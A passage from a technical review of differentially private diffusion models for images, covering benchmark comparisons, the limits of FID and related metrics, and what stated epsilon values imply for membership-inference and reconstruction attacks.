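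The researchers also tested values of $\varepsilon$ up to 20 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Results levelled off at about $\varepsilon = 10$, which they consider a good balance between privacy and quality. But the noise still doubles the Fashion-MNIST FID at that level.

### Why accuracy holds up better than appearance

A classifier needs only the features that distinguish the classes. The CelebA task is to tell men from women, and hair and face shape are still visible in a slightly blurred face. FID compares all of Inception's features, whether or not they help with the task.

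Suppose privacy noise makes the skin too smooth in every generated face, shifting every image's features by the same amount in a direction unrelated to sex. The covariances stay the same, so the FID is the square of the shift's length. A shift of 2.6 gives an FID of about 7, and a shift of 4.5 gives about 20. The classifier can do equally well in both cases because the shift is parallel to the boundary between men and women.

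FID and classifier accuracy can rank methods in opposite orders. In *DPImageBench*, Gong and colleagues tested private generators on EuroSAT's satellite photographs at $\varepsilon = 10$. Private Evolution had an FID of 48.1, and a classifier trained on its images was only 36.8% accurate. DPDM had a far worse FID of 168.8, but the classifier trained on its images was 72.8% accurate.

High accuracy on one task doesn't show that the images are useful for others. Artificial X-rays that train a good pneumonia classifier may still have lost the information needed to study bone density.

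### Twelve methods under the same rules

Published results are hard to compare because research groups use different networks, public images and values of $\delta$. For *DPImageBench*, Gong and colleagues reran twelve methods on seven private datasets. They shrank larger images to 32 pixels on a side and gave every diffusion model about 3.8 million parameters. They generated 60,000 images for each test and measured downstream accuracy along with six measures of appearance.

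The table shows the most accurate method for each dataset. PDP-Diffusion is the benchmark's version of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Best at ε = 1 | Best at ε = 10 | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6% (DP-FETA) | 98.1% (DP-FETA) | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.7% (DP-FETA) | 87.3% (DP-FETA) | 94.5% |
| CelebA | 90.8% (PrivImage) | 94.2% (DP-FETA) | 97.7% |
| Camelyon | 85.2% (PDP-Diffusion) | 87.0% (DP-LoRA) | 87.7% |
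| EuroSAT | 70.7% (DP-LoRA) | 83.6% (DP-LoRA) | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5% (PrivImage) | 78.4% (PrivImage) | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.4% (Private Evolution) | 33.2% (DP-LoRA) | 74.6% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the gap between the best private method and real images ranges from less than one point on Camelyon to 41 points on CIFAR-100. DP-FETA, which uses no public images, does best on digits and clothing. Methods that use public images do best on most of the other datasets. The ranking also depends on $\varepsilon$. On Fashion-MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the two methods that add noise to short summaries or to the loss do better than the others.

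The table makes private training look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because it shows whichever method turned out to score best. A hospital would have to choose a method in advance or use some of its privacy budget to test several. The best method on one dataset can do poorly on another. DP-LoRA was the best method on EuroSAT at both privacy levels, but on Fashion-MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$ it reached only 63.5%, 18 points behind DP-FETA.

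### Choosing the classifier without using the test images

A classifier's accuracy goes up and down during training, so researchers save many versions and choose one. According to Gong and colleagues, the published evaluations of Private Evolution, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage all used the version that scored highest on the private test images. This inflates the reported accuracy, because the highest of many scores on the same images is partly due to luck. The choice also depends on the private test images with no noise added to hide their influence, so the people in them get no protection, although the guarantee for the training images still holds.

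Gong and colleagues offer two sound alternatives:

- **Test each version on generated images.** This uses no private images. Compared with choosing on the test set, it lowered accuracy by an average of 4.48 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 3.00 points at $\varepsilon = 10$.
- **Test each version on a separate set of real images.** The researcher counts how many images each version labels correctly, adds random noise to each count and keeps the version with the highest noisy count. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.33 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1.12 points at $\varepsilon = 10$.

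The noise in the second procedure is tiny. At $\varepsilon = 1$ its standard deviation is about 1.4 images, compared with 5,000 images in the MNIST validation set. The procedure doesn't increase the total $\varepsilon$, because no image is in both the training set and the validation set. The first procedure probably underestimates how good the classifiers can be, since the version that does best on generated images may not do best on real ones.

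Some of the individual changes were much larger than the averages. For DP-LoRA on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$, choosing on the test set gave 76.6%, while choosing on generated images gave 25.8%. Choosing on separate real images gave 82.2%, which is higher than the 76.6% that should have been the maximum. That is possible only if the researchers trained the classifiers again, so the individual changes include random variation between runs. The averages are more reliable because they cover every method and dataset.

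### What FID misses

FID is too high when there are few images. With $n_r$ real images and $n_g$ generated ones, the expected squared distance between the two average feature lists is

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{n_r} + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{n_g}$$

The last two terms come purely from sampling, so two random halves of the same collection don't score zero. The covariances are even harder to estimate because Inception's usual feature list has 2,048 numbers, which gives each covariance matrix about 2.1 million distinct entries. A developer can generate 60,000 images to reduce the sampling error in the generated set, but a hospital with 500 scans can't add real images the same way.

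FID also relies on features that Inception learned from ImageNet. A network trained to recognise animals and household objects may miss the difference between healthy and diseased tissue. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, point to an alternative, the Fréchet Radiomic Distance, which uses clinically meaningful features and captures anatomical differences better.

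For medical images, a method with a better FID can still give lower downstream accuracy. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong and colleagues compared two methods on retinal scans at $\varepsilon = 10$, starting from a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medicine. Private Evolution had an FID of 39.5 and gave 39.1% downstream accuracy. Their own fine-tuning method had a much worse FID of 99.1 but gave 43.4%.

An older measure, the Inception Score, depends even more on ImageNet. The score is higher when Inception assigns each image to one of its ImageNet categories with high confidence, and when the set of images covers many categories. A tissue image that Inception classified as a sponge with high confidence would therefore raise the score. Private Evolution had the highest Inception Score on six of the seven datasets in *DPImageBench*, including Camelyon, where its images gave only 64.9% accuracy on a two-class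 task.

Preparing the images differently can change the FID a lot. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 10$, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA had FIDs of 99.1 and 95.4 in the benchmark, which left the digits at 28×28 pixels. At 32×32, the size used in the original papers, the FIDs were 13.4 and 12.1. Anyone comparing FIDs from two papers would need to check details like this first.

FID doesn't penalise copying. A generator that reproduced its training set exactly would get a perfect score against that set. FID can therefore overstate the quality lost to privacy noise, because some of that quality may have come from copied images. For this reason, *DPImageBench* includes Feature Likelihood Divergence, a measure that also considers novelty. A negative value is supposed to mean that the generated images are better than the real ones. Several private methods had negative values on Camelyon, but classifiers trained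 on their images were less accurate than one trained on real images.

Gong and colleagues approximated human judgement with ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people would prefer. Their scores are all negative, probably because the model was designed for much larger pictures. On CelebA, ImageReward gave a higher score to a GAN with an FID of 31.7 than to a diffusion model with an FID of 8.1. Without human raters, it's hard to know which measure was right.

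FID also combines realism and variety in one number, although privacy noise can affect them very differently. These are the precision and recall of DPDM in *From Easy to Hard++*:

| Dataset | Precision, ε = 10 | Precision, ε = 1 | Recall, ε = 10 | Recall, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
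| Camelyon | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

On MNIST, the stricter guarantee barely changed how realistic the generated digits were (precision), but the share of real digits that were close to a generated one (recall) fell from 73% to 15%. Recall fell by a larger proportion than precision on every dataset.

### Rare features and small classes

This loss of variety probably affects unusual images most. Suppose Anna is the only patient with a particular implant. At $\varepsilon = 1$, including her scan can make the model at most about 2.7 times as likely to learn to draw that implant. If the model would almost never draw the implant without her scan, it will almost never draw it with her scan either. The guarantee therefore prevents the model from learning most features that appear in only one image.

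The guarantee would allow the model to learn a feature shared by 50 patients, but privacy noise may still hide it. Some methods add noise to averages of sines and cosines. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this noise is 7% of the maximum signal for a class of 5,500 images, but it would be 7.4 times the maximum signal for a class of 50, so the noisy average would contain almost no information about the smaller class.

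To study how diffusion models trained without differential privacy handle rare features, Dombrowski and Kainz added small artificial marks to a few training images. The models either left the mark out of the images they generated or reproduced the whole training image that contained it. They did not put the mark on new, invented patients, which would have been the ideal result. Unusual prompts or labels tended to bring back the memorised image, while ordinary ones produced images without the mark, even when it had appeared repeatedly in the training data.

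A strict privacy guarantee prevents a model from reliably reproducing a single patient's scan, so a privately trained model would probably leave out marks that appear only in that scan. This would be a serious problem for a hospital that wanted artificial images of a rare disease. Dombrowski and Kainz didn't test private training, so this is an inference.

The benchmark gives some indirect evidence that private training works less well when classes are small. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the best private method reached 84% of the accuracy achieved with real images on CIFAR-10, which has 4,500 training images per class, but only 45% on CIFAR-100, which has 450. Some of that difference may arise because 100 classes are harder for the generator to keep apart than 10.

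A single accuracy figure can hide the complete loss of a class. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a classifier that never detects it can still be 99% accurate. *From Easy to Hard++* acknowledges that private synthetic images may amplify biases in the original data and recommends fairness audits, but its results are averages over whole datasets.

All of the benchmark's private datasets are larger than many hospital collections. EuroSAT is the smallest, with 21,000 training images, and its best private accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ was 27 points below the result with real images. Its small size also meant fewer training steps, because the DP-SGD methods made a fixed number of passes through the data. They trained for 842 steps on EuroSAT, compared with 3,974 on CelebA.

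### Resolution and model size

Almost every method got worse as the images got larger. The table gives FIDs on CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$ for the methods that fine-tune a publicly pretrained model, with downstream accuracy in brackets. The last row is the average for all methods in *DPImageBench*.

| Method | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | 8.1 (94.0%) | 91.7 (92.7%) | 121.1 (74.1%) |
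| PrivImage | 11.3 (92.0%) | 23.6 (91.3%) | 106.3 (61.2%) |
| DP-LoRA | 32.2 (92.0%) | 99.2 (82.6%) | 169.9 (78.0%) |
| DP-LDM | 40.4 (92.4%) | 110.7 (90.2%) | 156.1 (83.6%) |
| All methods | 87.5 (84.0%) | 188.4 (76.6%) | 218.4 (65.6%) |

About 61% of the test faces are women, so a classifier that always predicted "woman" would be about 61% accurate. At 128 pixels, the four methods averaged only a few percentage points better than that. PrivImage did no better than this baseline, even though it had the best FID of the four.

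Gong and colleagues explain that larger images have more complex structure, so the model needs more precise gradients, which are harder to get with DP-SGD.

Larger public models have since made higher resolutions possible. Dombrowski and Kainz are too pessimistic about faces when they write that differential privacy methods work only on low-resolution images. By May 2026, *DP-SAPF* had privately fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which has about a billion parameters, on CelebA faces at 256×256 pixels. Wang and colleagues' voting method had already produced 512×512 images, but it doesn't train a model on the private images.

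The successful runs on billion-parameter models updated only a small part of the model. When the same researchers updated the whole of Stable Diffusion with DP-SGD, the CelebA FID at $\varepsilon = 10$ rose from 23.6 to 274.6 and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 61.7%, about the same as always answering "woman". Ghalebikesabi and colleagues successfully updated a whole network, but it had 80 million parameters and made 32×32 images. Even 256×256 is small for medicine, where a chest X-ray is often more than 2,000 pixels on a side.

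### Separating the noise from the other causes

Much of the poor quality in *DPImageBench* comes from small networks and limited training. On 64×64 CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$, DP-LoRA had an FID of 99.2 in the benchmark, while Tsai and colleagues reported 8.4 for the same method with their own network and settings. Both results have the same $\varepsilon$, so privacy noise alone can't explain the difference.

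But a larger network doesn't always help. Gong and colleagues increased the size of PrivImage's network from 3.8 million to 44.2 million parameters and trained it on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.0% at 19.6 million parameters, then rose to only 79.5% at 44.2 million. Larger batches removed the dip, which suggests that privacy noise had caused it, but the largest network still reached only 79.5%.

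The experiments with Stable Diffusion in *DP-SAPF* allow a rough breakdown of the losses on CIFAR-10:

| Training images for the classifier | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 93.1% | |
| Generated, all attention layers fine-tuned, no privacy noise | 82.4% | −10.7 |
| Generated, only selected matrices fine-tuned, no privacy noise | 76.9% | −5.5 |
| Generated, only selected matrices fine-tuned, ε = 10 | 74.6% | −2.3 |

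The largest loss, 10.7 points, comes from replacing real images with generated ones and is unrelated to privacy. The noise directly causes a loss of 2.3 points. Another 5.5 points are lost because the developers fine-tuned fewer matrices. They did this only to stop the noise from ruining the model, so this loss is also due to privacy. In total, privacy accounts for about 7.8 points here, more than three times the direct effect of the noise.

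For the same reason, the FETA-Pro comparison probably underestimates how much image quality is lost to privacy. Its noise-free version kept the private version's 3.8-million-parameter network and large batches, and made only about 2,000 updates on MNIST in the DP-SGD stage. A developer who didn't need privacy could use a larger network and train it for much longer, as Ho and colleagues did.

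## What a stated ε promises

Loosening a guarantee from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $\varepsilon = 10$ usually makes the images a private model generates noticeably better, and many of the best results in this field are at $\varepsilon = 10$. A developer can calculate how much protection is lost, because differential privacy limits how well any attack can tell whose images were in the training set.

### From ε to limits on an attacker

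Suppose an attacker studies the hospital's generator and answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether Anna's scan was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of a yes when her scan was in the data, $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of a yes when it wasn't, $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. Putting these into the definition gives

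$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, and for the set of models on which the attacker answers no. That gives

$$1 - \mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$$

The attacker's advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

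$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

The table shows these limits, ignoring $\delta$. The last column is for an attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that Anna was a patient and then got a yes, which can multiply the odds by at most $e^\varepsilon$.

| ε | Maximum advantage | Maximum TPR at 1% FPR | Maximum TPR at 0.1% FPR | Belief after a yes, from 1% |
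|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 1.2% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The columns for low false positive rates matter most in practice, because an attacker who rarely makes a false claim that someone was in the training data can be confident about each claim. At $\varepsilon = 1$, such an attacker would miss nearly everyone who was in the data. At $\varepsilon = 10$, even with a small $\delta$, the guarantee doesn't rule out an almost perfect attack, though such an attack may not exist.

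The attack by Nasr and colleagues on diffusion models without privacy protection recognised 71% of training images at a 1% false positive rate. By the formula above, a guarantee rules out an attack this accurate only if its $\varepsilon$ is below about 4.3.

### Bounds without a level of protection

Some published privacy bounds are even less informative than $\varepsilon = 10$. They can be mathematically correct without giving a hospital a number it can use.

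The guarantee from a stated $\varepsilon$ can be too weak to rule out an attack. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) cites an earlier lower bound on an attacker's error in rebuilding a training image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is at least $1/(4(e^\varepsilon - 1))$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ this allows a typical error of 0.0034 per pixel, which is smaller than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, so the bound permits an essentially perfect copy. But when Hayes and colleagues tried to rebuild digits from a classifier's noisy gradients, without a shortlist of candidates, their attack began to work well only at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000.

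Another problem is a bound that depends on constants nobody can evaluate. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* proves that the advantage of a simple threshold attack is at most $2QL_s\beta$. Here $\beta$ is the most that removing one training image can change the model's loss on any image, $L_s$ converts a change in loss into a change in the attacker's score, and $Q$ is the highest density of that score. For a private diffusion model, the paper derives

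$$\beta \le \frac{4\bar\lambda\, L\, B\, C}{m}\sum_t \alpha_t$$

The developer knows the number of images $m$, the clipping norm $C$, the learning rates $\alpha_t$ and the average loss weight $\bar\lambda$, but not $L$ or $B$. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the network's output can change as its weights change, and there is no practical way to calculate a useful value for a deep network. $B$ is the largest prediction error the network could make. Strictly speaking, it is infinite, because the denoiser has to predict Gaussian noise, which has no maximum length. The paper's main text gives none of these constants a value.

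The formula doesn't include the privacy noise, so two runs with the same clipping and learning rates get the same bound, even if one has $\varepsilon = 1$ and the other has no privacy noise. The paper also uses the bound to argue that diffusion models leak more than GANs, because the constants are larger for diffusion models. A larger upper limit on leakage doesn't establish that more leakage occurs, so only the paper's experiments can support that claim.

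Research on diffusion models with no added privacy noise has a related difficulty. *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) studies models that generate categories instead of pixel values. It derives a privacy bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of training records, with constants that depend on the diffusion schedule. The paper also gives an algorithm for calculating the bound. The rate is discouraging because publishing one record at random also exposes each person with probability $1/s$. The paper's analysis suggests that a category with about one record in the data will make up a share of the output on the order of $1/s$. If Anna's record were the only one of its kind, a hospital that generated $s$ artificial records could expect perhaps one like hers, or a handful.

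For ordinary image models the position is worse, because a comparable guarantee is still an open problem, as Cheng and colleagues note.

### The full trade-off curve

The limits for $\varepsilon = 10$ look so weak partly because a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair describes DP-SGD badly. Every run satisfies many such pairs. A typical run with $\varepsilon = 10$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ also satisfies $\varepsilon = 5$ at $\delta = 0.032$. The second pair limits the TPR at a 0.1% FPR to $14.8\% + 3.2\% = 18\%$, while the first allows 99.995%, even though a $\delta$ of 0.032 would look alarming in a paper.

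Taking the best limit from every pair gives a trade-off curve, which shows the highest possible TPR at each FPR. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that developers should report this curve in a compact form. They found that for DP-SGD it nearly always matches the curve for telling a standard Gaussian from one shifted by $\mu$:

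$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

The maximum advantage is $2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 5 and 10 correspond to $\mu$ values of about 0.27, 1.12 and 2.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Advantage, from the pair | Advantage, from the curve | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the pair | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the curve |
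|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.425 | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.683 | 99.995% | 13.8% |

So $\varepsilon = 10$ does limit an attacker when it comes from DP-SGD. An attacker who wrongly flags one outsider in 1,000 as being in the training data can correctly flag at most about 14% of the people who are in it. That is still a lot of people if the data are medical records, and it is nearly 60 times the limit at $\varepsilon = 1$.

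Gomez and colleagues analyze the private classifier that De and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair alone would allow an attack with a 10% false positive rate to reach a true positive rate of 99.95%, but the full trade-off curve between the two rates limits it to 61%.

As a rule of thumb, the Gaussian curve is accurate when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps, overstating the maximum advantage by no more than two percentage points. The MNIST runs by Dockhorn and colleagues and by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues meet both conditions. The CIFAR-10 fine-tuning by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues took only 200 steps, so its curve would need a separate check. For Private Evolution, which adds Gaussian noise to vote counts, a developer can calculate the total $\mu$ directly by squaring the $\mu$ for each round, adding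 the squares, and taking the square root.

Reporting $\mu$ also lets readers compare results from papers that use different values of $\delta$. A run with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ has a slightly stronger guarantee ($\mu = 1.26$) than one with $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ ($\mu = 1.31$), despite its larger $\varepsilon$.

Any error in calculating $\varepsilon$ has to be an overestimate. Cheng and colleagues found that a fast approximation for the leakage from diffusion sampling sometimes understated $\varepsilon$, so they report only values from a slower method that always rounds up.

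### How much of an image could an attacker recover?

Many people would mind less about an attacker learning that their photograph was in a training set than about the attacker seeing the photograph. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, propose a guarantee for this case. They assume an attacker who knows every training image except one and has some prior idea of what the missing image might be. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of a successful guess without seeing the model. A procedure is robust if no attack can raise the chance above some stated level $\gamma$. With $\delta = 0$, differential privacy gives

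$$\gamma = e^{\varepsilon} \kappa$$

This makes the attacker's prior knowledge as important as $\varepsilon$. If an attacker's chance of guessing a picture beforehand is one in a trillion, then $\varepsilon = 10$ raises it to at most about one in 45 million. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the limit becomes roughly one in 100,000, nearly all of it from $\delta$. So a guarantee that barely limits membership inference can still make an attacker very unlikely to recover an unfamiliar photograph. Balle and colleagues conclude that very weak guarantees are enough when the attacker knows little about the target.

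Hayes and colleagues tightened the limit for DP-SGD by calculating it from the noise multiplier, the chance that an image enters a batch, and the number of steps. Their limit is the same trade-off curve, with $\kappa$ in place of the false positive rate. In their example, the attacker wants only the four digits on the number plate in a photograph of a car, and has one chance in 10,000 of guessing them. The table uses the Gaussian curve at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

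| What the attacker has to guess | Chance without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 50% | 60.6% | 86.9% | 97.7% |
| Which of ten images was used | 10% | 15.5% | 43.6% | 76.4% |
| Four digits | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the number plate is still fairly safe, but a yes-or-no fact has almost no guaranteed protection.

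These limits are close to what a very well-informed attacker can achieve. Hayes and colleagues built an attack in which the attacker sees every noisy gradient from training and subtracts the contributions of the images they already know. The attacker then compares the remainder with the gradient of each candidate image and picks the best match. The attack's success rate almost reached the limit against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step. Someone who downloads a finished model has much less information. An earlier attack that used only the final weights failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

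Even a limit on reconstruction depends on more than $\varepsilon$. Hayes and colleagues compared runs of 100 steps that all had $\varepsilon = 4$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, with ten candidate images. The limit on the attacker's success was about 35% when each image had a 99% chance of being in any given batch, and about 20% when that chance was 1%. The likely reason is that, with a 1% chance per batch, an image has a 37% chance of never being used, and then the model reveals nothing about it. With a $\delta$ as small as $10^{-5}$, the value of $\varepsilon$ depends mainly on rare runs that leak a lot, while reconstruction success depends more on ordinary runs.

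Other researchers vary the attacker's knowledge. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) also measures success against a baseline attacker who never sees the output. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) considers an attacker who can tamper with the model during training but knows only general features of the images, such as their size. This could happen if several hospitals trained a model together and one was dishonest. The paper derives limits on the expected error of the rebuilt image, some of which require no information about the dataset.

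### Anna is in the data, but what does her scan show?

An attacker may already know that Anna was a patient and want to learn her diagnosis. The relevant comparison is then between a dataset with a scan that shows a tumour and one with a healthy scan in its place. This is the replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets, but most DP software, including the Opacus library that Dockhorn and colleagues used, calculates $\varepsilon$ for add-or-remove.

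Replacing one scan with another can move the sum of clipped gradients by $2C$, twice as far as adding a scan can, if the two gradients point in opposite directions. According to Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, the general rule for converting an add-or-remove guarantee to replace-one is

$$\varepsilon' = 2\varepsilon, \qquad \delta' = (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

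At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives $\varepsilon' = 2$ and $\delta' = 3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which is still a respectable guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it gives $\varepsilon' = 20$ and $\delta' = 0.22$, which is useless. A calculation specific to DP-SGD gives better figures, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend using one.

The same gap looks smaller on the trade-off curve. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether Anna was a patient can be right at most 55% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 84% at $\varepsilon = 10$. For an attacker who starts with even odds on her diagnosis, the limits are 61% and 98%.

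Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether the difference matters outside the worst case. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures thousands of times, with a chosen picture in half the runs and a replacement in the other half. The leakage exceeded the add-or-remove $\varepsilon$ but stayed within the replace-one $\varepsilon$. The effect was weaker when each picture appeared in fewer batches. When they trained a network from scratch on shopping records, inserting altered records no longer pushed the leakage above the add-or-remove $\varepsilon$, so they had to manipulate the gradients directly.

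### One person in many images

If a record is one image, a patient with several scans gets a weaker guarantee. The rule that Pradhan and colleagues cite for $k$ records multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$ and increases $\delta$ to

$$\delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$$

If each scan has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the guarantee for five scans together is $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.0009$. On the Gaussian curve, $\mu$ rises from 0.27 to about 1.34, and the maximum true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from 0.24% to 4%. At $\varepsilon = 10$ per scan, five scans would have practically no guaranteed protection.

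The tests of Private Evolution included an extreme case, a set of 200 photographs of two cats. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ could hide any one photograph but not what either cat looked like. Revealing their appearance was harmless, and even the purpose of the test, but 200 photographs of two people would have the same guarantee.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. If each copy counts as a separate record, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per record becomes $\varepsilon = 100$ for a picture that appears in the training set 100 times, as most of those extracted from Stable Diffusion did. Image-level protection is therefore weakest for the pictures that a model is most likely to memorise, unless the developer removes the copies before training.

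In the December 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues use the term "unit of privacy" for what one record represents, and consider it in many ways more important than $\varepsilon$. They imagine a café that sells 632 spiced lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee for each purchase hides whether that customer bought 609 or 610, but an attacker might still learn that the customer bought hundreds. Their usual remedy is to limit how many records each person can contribute and increase the noise in proportion to that limit.

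A hospital training a diffusion model could instead treat each patient as one record. It would sample patients rather than scans, average the loss over all of a patient's scans and clip the gradient once, much as noise multiplicity does with noisy copies of a single scan. The noise multiplier would still have to rise, because 10,000 scans from 2,000 patients would count as only 2,000 records, and each patient would be in a larger share of the batches.

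### Batches that were not random samples

Many developers shuffle their data into equal batches but state an $\varepsilon$ that assumes independent random sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) finds a substantial gap between the guarantees for the two procedures and advises caution in reporting $\varepsilon$. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats shuffling as the normal way to implement DP-SGD.

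Shuffling removes some of the attacker's uncertainty, because the attacker knows that each pass through the data uses Anna's scan exactly once. With independent sampling, the scan has roughly a 37% chance of not being used in the same number of steps, and it might be used two or three times.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested models that were trained on shuffled batches but whose stated $\varepsilon$ assumed independent sampling. For a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST with batches of 100 and a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1, they found that the real value was at least 3.46. An $\varepsilon$ of 3.46 allows an attack a true positive rate of up to 3.2% at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 0.27% for an $\varepsilon$ of 1. With batches of 1,000, the same test gave a lower bound of 0.96, so it found no violation.

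The stated $\varepsilon$ is even less reliable if the shuffling is incomplete. Some programs split the data into fixed batches and shuffle only the order of the batches. At a stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.0 for this shortcut. They found this shortcut, or a similar one that shuffles only part of the data at a time, in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training.

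Private diffusion models are probably less exposed than these figures suggest. The largest gaps occurred with small batches, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that shuffling can be significantly worse when the noise multiplier is small, but Dockhorn and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and multipliers of 2.5 and above on MNIST. Some of the runs with batches of 128 or 256 would be more exposed if they used shuffling.

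Sampling assumptions can fail in other ways too. Cheng and colleagues point out that with a fixed batch size, an added image has to replace another, so the clipped average can change by $2C/B$ instead of $C/B$. They also reuse one random group of images for many denoising steps, and explain that they can therefore count the privacy benefit of sampling only once per group. Counting it at every step would understate $\varepsilon$.

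### The runs that nobody published

A stated $\varepsilon$ nearly always covers only the final training run, not the earlier search for good settings. The maximum privacy loss from such a search is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer trains 25 models at $\varepsilon = 1$ each and compares them without using the private training images again. The squares of the $\mu$ values add up, so the total $\mu$ is $\sqrt{25} \times 0.27 \approx 1.34$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 6. That is the guarantee for publishing all 25 models. Publishing only the best one should normally reveal much less, because all it reveals about the other 24 is that they did worse.

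The true $\varepsilon$ of a tuned model with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1 is probably much closer to 1 than to 6, but a guarantee requires proof. Developers can avoid this problem by tuning on public images or by reusing settings from an earlier paper that used different data.

### Official guidance

No official body has set a limit on $\varepsilon$ for image generators. The 2023 NIST draft reports a consensus that $\varepsilon \le 1$ gives strong protection in most real situations, but less certainty about larger values. Many organisations have used an $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 20. According to the draft, values towards the top of this range may provide meaningful privacy in some cases but not in others. The draft describes the choice of $\varepsilon$ as an open research question. Near and colleagues published the final guidelines in March 2025.

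By the draft's standard, models trained at $\varepsilon = 1$ strongly protect a single image, and those trained at $\varepsilon = 10$ fall in the uncertain range. The trade-off curve supports a similar reading. At $\varepsilon = 10$, a model could reveal a good deal about who was in the data, but it is unlikely to reveal an image to someone who has not already seen it.

The draft gives more definite advice on how to report a guarantee. It prefers definitions such as Gaussian differential privacy, which is described by $\mu$, because an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee on its own permits a complete failure with probability $\delta$. Developers who convert to $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ should normally use $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and publish the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion. They should also say what counts as one record.

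In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that companies and government agencies often leave out parts of their privacy guarantees, which can mislead people about how strong the protection is. The paper proposes a standard privacy label. For a diffusion model, a useful label would state $\mu$ or the full privacy curve, whether a record is an image or a person, which definition of neighbouring datasets applies, how the developer formed the batches, and whether $\varepsilon$ includes the tuning runs.

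## How much leakage has been measured

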